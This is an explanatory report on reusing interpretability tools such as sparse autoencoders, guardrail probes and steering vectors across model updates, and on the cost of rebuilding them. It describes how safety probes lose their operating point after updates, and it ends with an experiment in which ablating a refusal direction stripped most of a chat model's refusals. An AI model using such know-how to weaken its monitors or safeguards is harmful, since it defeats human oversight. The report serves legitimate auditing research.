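# Reusing interpretability tools across successive model releases to cut the cost of auditing

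## Interpretability tools and why a new release puts them in doubt

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, it has produced tools that read or change a model's internal numbers. Some are catalogues of labelled directions in the space of those numbers. Others are small classifiers that flag prompts that look harmful, or vectors that push the model toward a certain behaviour. Auditors use these tools to examine models, and developers have begun to run them in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse detectors in Gemini.

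Researchers build each tool on one model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), for example, specify in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they built theirs on the fine-tuned version 3.0 of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released on March 4, 2024. But developers often compress, fine-tune and replace their models, and some tools are expensive to build. An auditor who receives a changed model therefore has to find out whether the old tools still work on it.

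### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are called the model's activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of how a transformer's layers pass information to one another. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that all the layers share. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, does its computation, and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Its length is the model's width, or hidden size, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to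 tens of thousands in large ones.

Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model of 200 million parameters, after simplifying one normalisation step that depends slightly on the choice of axes. A random rotation barely changed the model's loss, which was about 3.02. They also found that training does favour some axes, on which a few coordinates take extreme values, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. But this preference is no reason to expect two training runs to store the same concept in the same direction.

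### Dictionaries

Many researchers think that a model represents a concept as a direction in the residual stream, and that it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, write its two halves as

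$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros; in Gemma Scope, it does this to any entry below a threshold learned for that entry. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{dec}$ by its number in the list and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the use of many entries. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents. The more common word is feature, which refers to a direction together with the inputs that activate it and the label someone has given it.

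In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of zero and thresholds of 4.2. For the activation (2, 4), the encoder computes 2, 4 and 4.4. Only 4.4 exceeds the threshold, so $f(x)$ = (0, 0, 4.4). The decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), with a squared error of 0.64.

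If the model is rotated by a quarter turn in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged, the same prompt produces (−4, 2). The old encoder computes −4, 2 and −0.8. None of these clears the threshold, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the squared error is 20.

Real dictionaries are larger, and they never reconstruct activations exactly, even on the model they were trained on. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

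A feature's label is based on the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of a few chosen features by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature fitted the label. Texts that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, but texts that activated it weakly fitted less well. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label. Because a label describes one model's activations, updating the model can make the label wrong even if the dictionary file stays the same.

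### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. In the linear version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each token's activation by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b.$$

If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe with $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), $b$ = 0 and an alarm threshold of 4 would score the toy activation at 4.4 and flag it. After the quarter turn, the same prompt would score −0.8 and raise no alarm.

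In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted each probe on 3,200 harmful and benign prompts. They then scored at least 1,000 separate benign prompts and set the probe's threshold to flag at most 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on about ten of the highest scores.

Steering vectors change a model's activations instead of classifying them. The usual recipe starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. The researcher records the activations for both at one layer and averages the differences:

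$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right).$$

Adding $\lambda v$ to the residual stream at that layer while the model runs pushes its behaviour toward the positive side, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) applies this to multiple-choice questions and shuffles which letter marks the positive answer, since otherwise the vector might encode little more than the letter. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists variants that use a single pair or replace the mean of the differences with their first principal component.

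An auditor who keeps one of these tools for reuse has to keep more than its weights. A dictionary needs the labels that describe its directions. A probe needs its threshold, the mean and spread used to standardise the activations, and the benign prompts used to set the threshold, with their original scores. A steering vector needs its layer and multiplier. After a model update, the validation data matter most for all of these tools, because they let an auditor repeat the original test.

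### How to measure whether a tool works

The most direct measure for dictionaries is reconstruction error, the average squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Dividing it by the error of always guessing the average activation gives the fraction of variance unexplained. If the average activation in the toy case were zero, that fraction would be 0.64/20, or 3.2%, before the rotation and 100% after it. L0, the average number of features active per token, should be reported with the error because a dictionary can reconstruct better simply by using more features.

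A small error may still fall on something the model needs. Researchers therefore splice the dictionary into the model: they replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers run, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues report the plain increase in loss. Others report loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

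$$1 - \frac{L_{spliced} - L_{original}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}},$$

where $L_{zero}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. The score flatters dictionaries on the residual stream, since zeroing the stream wrecks the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give a striking example from OpenAI. Their dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with the dictionary spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

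All these figures are averages, and a good average can hide broken features. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, point out that a score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of features misbehave, if the others compensate. A feature may fail to activate when it should, or it may activate correctly but no longer affect the output when switched off. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for dictionaries, therefore treats reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

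The most common summary of a probe's performance is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In use, however, a probe works at a set threshold, and its performance there depends on its false-positive rate (the share of benign inputs it flags) and its true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs it catches). Together these rates are its operating point. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases when the false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

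AUC also doesn't reveal a uniform shift in scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but more benign prompts can cross the old threshold than it was set to allow.

### Kinds of update

Compression is the change intended to alter the model least. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both should leave the model's answers nearly unchanged, but they slightly alter every activation downstream of the changed weights.

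Gupte and colleagues work out how much this matters for a fixed dictionary. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the expected squared shift in that layer's output is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \,\lVert \Delta W v_i \rVert^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are the principal directions of the layer's inputs and $\lambda_i$ measures how large the inputs are along each. Changes along heavily used directions therefore do most of the damage. Simply deleting the smallest weights ignores this, and it harmed dictionaries more than methods that take the inputs into account.

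Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran one frozen Gemma Scope dictionary on Gemma 2 2B quantised to progressively lower precision. A feature counted as surviving if its activations before and after quantisation correlated above 0.9 on the same tokens. Of the active features, 99.1% survived at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits and 12.4% at 4 bits. The features lost at 6 bits still had correlations of at least 0.5. The 7-bit model predicted the test text better than the original, so the usual quality check would have passed it. Duan used plain rounding, the crudest method, and more careful ones may do less harm.

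Some quantisation methods also deliberately change the hidden state's coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies the weight matrices by a rotation before rounding them. The rotation changes the hidden state's coordinates but not the model's output. A dictionary made before the change would fail, as in the toy case, unless its owner applied the same rotation to it.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, can alter a model more than quantisation does. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weights and trains small add-on matrices, which an operator can keep separate or merge into the model; QLoRA does the same on top of a quantised model. Probes lose more performance after fine-tuning than after quantisation. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, suggests that this is because quantisation is designed to preserve what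 the model computes and fine-tuning is not, so even a small adapter can turn the internal directions away from those the probe learned. The study did not trace which directions moved, but fresh probes on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had moved and was still present.

Post-training is a chain of such steps. The developer of the open model OLMo 2 started with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tuned it on example answers. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, before arriving at the final chat model. The input format also changes, from raw text for a base model to text in a template that marks who is speaking for a chat model. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of Gemma Scope on base models, with a few dictionaries on a chat model for comparison,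 so anyone who studies a Gemma 2 chat model will probably be using dictionaries trained on its base model.

A new version number can reflect many kinds of change. Shire and Kim collected public pairs of model versions with equal parameter counts and widths. Between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the maximum input length rose from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens and the encoding of word positions changed. The chat version also gained a default block of system text. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model went from 32,000 to 32,768 vocabulary entries between versions 0.2 and 0.3. A new tokenizer may split the same sentence at different places, in which case the two models' activations no longer match token by token. An outsider cannot tell from the version number alone whether the developer continued from the old weights or started over.

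A new training run breaks the link between the old tool and the model. If the width changes, as it does from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 in the pairs that Shire and Kim considered, the old tool cannot run because its vectors have the wrong length. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained a new suite of tools for Gemma 3, covering every layer of five model sizes. An equal width is riskier because the old probe still returns a score, even though the directions it learned may mean nothing in the new model.

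### Reuse, adapt, rebuild

Reusing a tool means applying it to an updated model unchanged, with the same threshold and labels. A tool is stale if it no longer works on the updated model as it did on the old one. Whether it is stale depends on the measure. For example, a probe can have the same AUC on both models but different error rates at the original threshold.

Adapting a tool means adjusting it without starting over. A probe may need only a new threshold, while a dictionary may need a round of further training on the new activations. The auditor can also build a realignment map by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a function, usually a matrix $A$, that turns each new activation $x'$ back into the old one. The old probe then scores $w \cdot (A x')$ instead of $w \cdot x'$. In the toy case, $A$ reverses the quarter turn, sending (−4, 2) back to (2, 4) and returning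 the score to 4.4. This repair is exact because the update was a pure rotation. After fine-tuning, even the best map leaves some error, so the auditor has to measure how well the tool still works.

Rebuilding a tool means training it from scratch on the new model. For a probe, the auditor fits a small classifier on prompts they may already have. Rebuilding a dictionary requires collecting activations from billions of tokens and labeling features that no one has looked at yet.

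## What it costs to rebuild the tools for each release

Building dictionaries for a new model requires running the model to collect activations, storing them, training a dictionary for each layer and size, labeling the features, and testing the result. Developers and researchers have published figures for each step, but mostly from different projects, so the figures can't be added to get the total for one project.

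### Collecting and storing activations

Collecting activations only requires the model to read text, which is much faster than generating it because the model can read many tokens at once but must generate them one at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers modified a high-speed model-serving program to copy out the residual stream at one layer. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines took six hours to process 3 billion tokens, or about 480 GPU-hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

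Building tools for chat models takes an extra step, because the text used to build them should resemble the models' real conversations. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets and had each model write its own responses. A successor would respond differently, so they would have to generate the responses again.

Activations take up far more room than text. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a suite of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, puts a token of text at 2 bytes and its activation at one point in the model at 4,096 times as much. The total is

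$$\text{storage} = \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{sites},$$

where a site is one point in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes per number and needed about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B. For all of Gemma Scope, they stored about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 petabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a figure of about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, five times as much.

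The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. Goodfire's 3 billion activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes each. Activations from Gemma 2 9B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as the model Goodfire used, took up roughly 14,000 bytes each. Compression and precision explain part of this, but the main reason is that a model's width grows much more slowly than its parameter count.

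Builders can avoid most of the storage by generating activations as they need them. The *Llama Scope* team filled a buffer, trained on half of it, and then refilled it. Lieberum and colleagues instead stored everything so they could retrain dictionaries with different settings. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. Neither approach helps much with the next release, because a new dictionary needs activations from the new model.

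### Training the dictionaries

In 2024, the largest dictionaries covered a single layer. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They note that, for a layer of fixed width, training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Much of that compute was wasted on dead features, whose share rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the 4-million-feature one and 65% in the 34-million-feature one. That left about 2.7 million working features in the 4-million dictionary and 11.7 million in the 34-million one, so eight times as many features gave only about four times as many working ones.

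Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, of which only about 7% were dead. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, and had to split the dictionary into 512 parts. Even OpenAI lacked the compute to keep training it until it stopped improving.

For Gemma Scope, also from 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. The main release had more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. A single dictionary took fairly little compute. One with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds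 per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's older TPU chips, and at that speed 8 billion tokens take about a day.

Suites have grown since then. McDougall and colleagues trained 12 dictionaries for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, one for each combination of three sites, two widths and two levels of sparsity. A 60-layer model would need 720, and its chat version another 720. They shortened the training of the chat dictionaries by starting from the base ones. They also trained wider dictionaries at four layers, and several kinds of tool that span layers. Google DeepMind says the project trained over a trillion parameters in total.

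*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with dictionaries for every layer. The 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B has two sets, for a total of 128 dictionaries of 81,920 features each. Such suites can sometimes be trained without a huge cluster. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports using 14 GPUs to train dictionaries at three positions per layer of Qwen3 models.

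The GPU time needed to train a single dictionary varies widely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on the older A100 for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, but 352 hours for one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second model is slightly smaller, and both dictionaries used the same text and the same ratio of features to width. Hour counts from one project are therefore at best a rough guide to how long training will take in another.

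Separate dictionaries need one training run per layer, so *ScopeSAE* (2026) proposes a method that considers several layers in one run. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with nine candidate layers, a run took 7.9 hours on one GPU, though it used only 100 million tokens.

Another approach is to train with less precise numbers. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, the Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire stored the weights in 16 bits and the optimiser's running averages in 8. For a dictionary of 262,144 features on Gemma 2 2B, this cut memory use by 55% and made each step 1.4 times as fast. The researcher also recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and with both changes fitted a dictionary of 1,048,576 features onto one H100. That test ran for 200 steps and took 0.78 seconds per 4,096 tokens. At that speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that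 Lieberum and colleagues used for their million-feature dictionaries would take about 35 days.

### Labelling the features

The usual way to label a feature is to show a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and ask for a description. A model then tests the description by using it to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied this method to 540 features, using GPT-4.1 and 40 passages per feature to write the descriptions. Writing the descriptions cost about $5 and testing them cost $45, for a total of about 9 cents per feature.

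*Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives a formula for the price of one description:

$$c = P_{in}\,(T_{prompt} + T_{feature}) + P_{out}\,T_{out}.$$

The $P$ terms are the prices of input and output tokens. $T_{prompt}$ counts the tokens in the instructions, $T_{feature}$ counts those in the feature's passages, and $T_{out}$ counts those in the answer. At the time of that work, OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini. If the instructions and passages total 1,500 tokens and the answer is 50 tokens, a description costs $0.000255.

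The price of labeling features fell sharply in 2024. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Some newer methods are designed to produce better labels at a higher cost per feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that goes through four rounds of writing a description, testing it on new text and revising it. With GPT-4o mini, this cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a single description. With the most capable models, it would cost up to $0.13 per feature.

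One of the two *Qwen-Scope* sets for Qwen3.5-27B has 64 × 81,920 = 5,242,880 features. Labelling all of them would cost:

| Method | Price per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One description, GPT-4o mini (the example above) | $0.000255 | $1,300 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | $0.00087 | $4,500 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0057 | $29,700 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $31,500 |
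| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, description and test | $0.093 | $485,000 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, most capable models | up to $0.13 | up to $682,000 |

The most expensive labeling method costs about 500 times as much as the cheapest, so the total cost depends more on how carefully the auditor wants each label tested than on almost anything else. Tested labels can cost more than the computing. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, collecting Goodfire's activations from Kimi K2 cost about $1,400. Tested labels for a million features, at 9.3 cents each, would cost $93,000.

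An auditor can save money by testing fewer features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, estimates that having a language model judge all 2,048 features of a dictionary would cost about $420. Judging only the features that also appear in independently trained dictionaries would cut that to $43, but it requires training those other dictionaries first. It may be simpler to label only the features that activate on the prompts used in the audit. A thousand tested labels would cost about $93.

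### Testing the new dictionaries

Evaluating a dictionary once takes little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran six standard evaluations five times on each of four dictionaries. This took about 40 H100-hours, or about 2 for each round on one dictionary, plus about $30 for a language model to judge the labels. At that rate, one round on the 720 dictionaries of a 60-layer model would take about 1,440 H100-hours.

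Repeated testing takes more compute time than training. The same researchers trained 16 dictionaries in about 84 H100-hours, then spent 500 to 650 hours evaluating 244 snapshots saved during training. An auditor wouldn't normally need to evaluate so many, but anyone who tries several training recipes will have to run a round of tests for each one.

Standard tests can also miss damage from cost-saving training methods. Goodfire's experiments with 8-bit running averages found no significant loss on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But on the first token of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are unusually large, the reconstruction error was 23 times as high as with full precision. Rounding the averages up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level. The researchers had deliberately excluded these tokens from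 the training data, so the test measures how the dictionary handles unfamiliar large inputs.

### Why probes are cheaper

A probe needs far less text than a dictionary. At 200 tokens per prompt, the roughly 4,200 prompts used for one of Shire and Kim's probes total 840,000 tokens. One machine would process them in a minute at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2. Fitting the classifier then takes little compute and can run on an ordinary processor.

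Fitting many probes adds to the compute needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, mostly to train transcoders (which are related to dictionaries and imitate part of a layer's computation) and to collect activations for a probing benchmark. Fitting the benchmark's probes took another several thousand CPU-hours. These totals leave out exploratory runs, so the whole project used more compute.

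Labelled examples account for most of the expense of a single probe. If the labels describe the prompt, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, an auditor can reuse the examples on the next model. If they describe what the model did, such as whether it lied, the next model has to produce new answers and someone has to label them. A stricter alarm threshold also requires more benign prompts, about ten times as many to set a 0.1% false-positive rate as reliably as a 1% rate.

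### How the cost grows with model size

A dictionary with $n$ features for a residual stream of width $d$ has about $2nd$ weights, and training it on $T$ tokens takes compute roughly proportional to $ndT$. For ordinary models, *Qwen-Scope* always uses 16 times as many features as the width. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-27B, the width grows from 2,048 to 5,120 and the number of layers from 28 to 64. With one dictionary per layer, the total number of dictionary weights grows by a factor of 14, from 3.8 billion to 53.7 billion, while the model's parameter count grows by a factor of 16. In both cases, the dictionaries together have about twice as many weights as the model. With this recipe and a fixed number of training tokens, the compute needed to train the dictionaries grows about as fast as the model's parameter count.

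Larger dictionaries need more text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before a GPT-4 dictionary stops improving grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For a fixed model width, compute therefore grows as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the number of features takes about three times as much compute. If the same exponent held for Qwen, the larger suite would need 1.8 times as much text and about 26 times as much training compute as the smaller one, so compute would grow faster than model size. Gao and colleagues expect the exponent to rise eventually, since otherwise the amount of data per feature would shrink to almost nothing.

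"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and that adding features reduces the error less than it does in smaller models. If the number of features has to grow faster than model width, the cost of rebuilding the tools will grow faster than it would at a fixed ratio. The measurements cover one layer of one family of models, so the rate of growth for other models is uncertain.

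Parameter counts are especially misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, but its residual stream is no wider than that of Qwen3-1.7B, and a set of dictionaries with the usual ratio has only 6.4 billion weights. *Qwen-Scope* also includes a set four times as wide to pick up finer distinctions, so dictionaries for a model with a narrow stream can still be expensive to train.

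Tools that span layers scale worse. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters in these tools grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute would grow the same way, but the researchers kept its growth roughly linear by skipping inactive features.

### Release frequency

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. A developer with enough GPUs could collect activations from one layer of each model overnight, as Goodfire did, and train a dictionary before the next release.

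A full suite is much harder to fit in. The 60-layer example has 1,440 dictionaries, counting the chat versions. If each took 12 H100-hours, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the suite would occupy 60 GPUs for twelve days, and a large model's wider residual stream would increase that time. Tested labels for a suite the size of the Qwen3.5-27B set would cost about $1.9 million over four releases.

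*Qwen-Scope* trained separate dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but those are two generations of models. When releases come as quickly as four in seven weeks, some may be closely related, and a developer who can show that the old dictionaries still work on those models can avoid most of the cost of rebuilding them.

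## Testing an old dictionary on an updated model

Before training a new dictionary, an auditor can run the old one on the updated model and measure how well it still works. This test takes much less text than training. Duan used only 500,000 tokens for the quantisation tests on Gemma 2 2B.

### Running the test

The auditor runs the same text, split into the same tokens, through both models and saves the activations at the dictionary's layer. The remaining steps are:

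1. Encode both sets of activations with the unchanged dictionary, and record the fraction of variance unexplained and L0 for each model.
2. Splice the dictionary into each model and record how much the loss rises. Record each model's ordinary loss as well.
3. For each feature, correlate its activations in the old model with its activations in the new one, token by token.
4. Repeat all of this separately for unusual tokens, such as the marker that opens each sequence, and for text in the chat template.

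A change in L0 in either direction is a warning. If it rises, the dictionary uses more features to describe the same text, and if it falls, some features no longer reach their thresholds. However, L0 can't change in dictionaries that always keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

The correlation for feature $j$ is

$$c_j = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(f_j(x_t),\; f_j(x'_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the old and new activations on token $t$. The share of features that survive depends heavily on the cutoff, which Duan set at 0.9. For Pythia-70M, a small research model, 80% of features survived 6-bit quantisation with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The auditor should therefore pick a cutoff before looking at the results. Running the original model against itself is a useful check on the software, since every feature should then score 1, as it did for Duan.

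Duan scored only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens. A feature for a rare and dangerous request could easily fall below that threshold, so an auditor who cares about such a feature has to add texts that activate it.

With a fixed dictionary, any difference in the readings comes from the model. Training a second dictionary on the new model and looking for matching features is less reliable, because two dictionaries differ even when the model doesn't. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained several dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points. Fewer than 4% of the features in one had a clear counterpart in another.

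### Base and chat models

Kissane and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024 on pairs of base and chat models. They trained dictionaries on the middle-layer residual stream of each model, then swapped them. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, splicing the base dictionary into the chat model raised the loss about as much as splicing in the chat model's own dictionary, although the base dictionary used more features per token on Mistral. The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, which the researchers attributed to the unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions.

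Even the successful swaps worked only after the researchers left out some tokens. In every model, fewer than 1% of activations had far larger norms than the rest, and a dictionary from the other model could not reconstruct them. In the Mistral chat model, 99% of these were on the opening marker or on newlines. When the dictionary was spliced in, errors on these few tokens caused further errors and dominated the averages. An auditor can also leave these tokens out of the averages, but should then report them separately, because the deployed model still processes them.

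Most of this testing used web text. The researchers also tested both dictionaries on about 50 instructions with the Mistral chat model's answers. Both reconstructed these less well than web text, but the base dictionary still did about as well as the chat one.

A student project for an AI safety course, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for one task. It used 256,000 tokens and one layer per model:

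| | Mistral-7B, base | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, base | Fine-tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss when spliced | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Variance explained | 68% | 58% | 97% | −1,027% |
| Mean feature correlation with base | – | 0.96 | – | 0.39 |

The negative figure means that the dictionary did far worse than guessing the average activation every time. About a tenth of the Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8, though the students thought this might be noise. The Python model's developer had started from the chat version, so the Python model was two updates away from the base model. Kissane and colleagues had already found that the first update was enough to make the dictionary fail.

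For Mistral, the spliced loss barely moved, but the variance left unexplained rose from 32% to 42%. An auditor who looked only at the loss would have missed this increase.

The students also compared the raw activations, which doesn't require a dictionary. The average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. A low value seems like a good reason to expect an old dictionary to work poorly on the updated model, though two pairs of models are limited evidence.

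### Old features, new activation patterns

A chat model has different weights from its base model, and it usually receives different text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. They then measured how well the dictionaries reconstructed activations from the base model on web text, the base model on chats, and the chat model on chats. Moving from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving to the chat model added another 2–3%.

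Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text, not the update. An auditor who tests an old dictionary only on the new model's chats will attribute both losses to the update. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter as much training text.

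The usual explanation for these transfers was that the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. When they ran identical web text through both models, 13–17% of tokens had activations with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, they compared the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert x' - \hat{x}' \rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x' - x \rVert^2}.$$

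A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation is closer to that activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary could describe part of what had changed, but it did so with different features. The two sets of active features had an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Each dictionary used 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

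The researchers call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. A low overlap could also mean that the dictionary fits the new activations badly and picks poor features. They reject this explanation because reconstruction got only 7–9% worse, but that figure averages all tokens, while the overlap comes from the tokens that changed most.

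Their experiment on refusal is better evidence. They computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from harmful and harmless instructions, using the usual method for steering vectors. They then approximated this direction by combining the 64 features from the base dictionary that activated most strongly on harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. The approximation was rough, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. But when they removed the combined direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, similar to the drop from removing the true refusal direction. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

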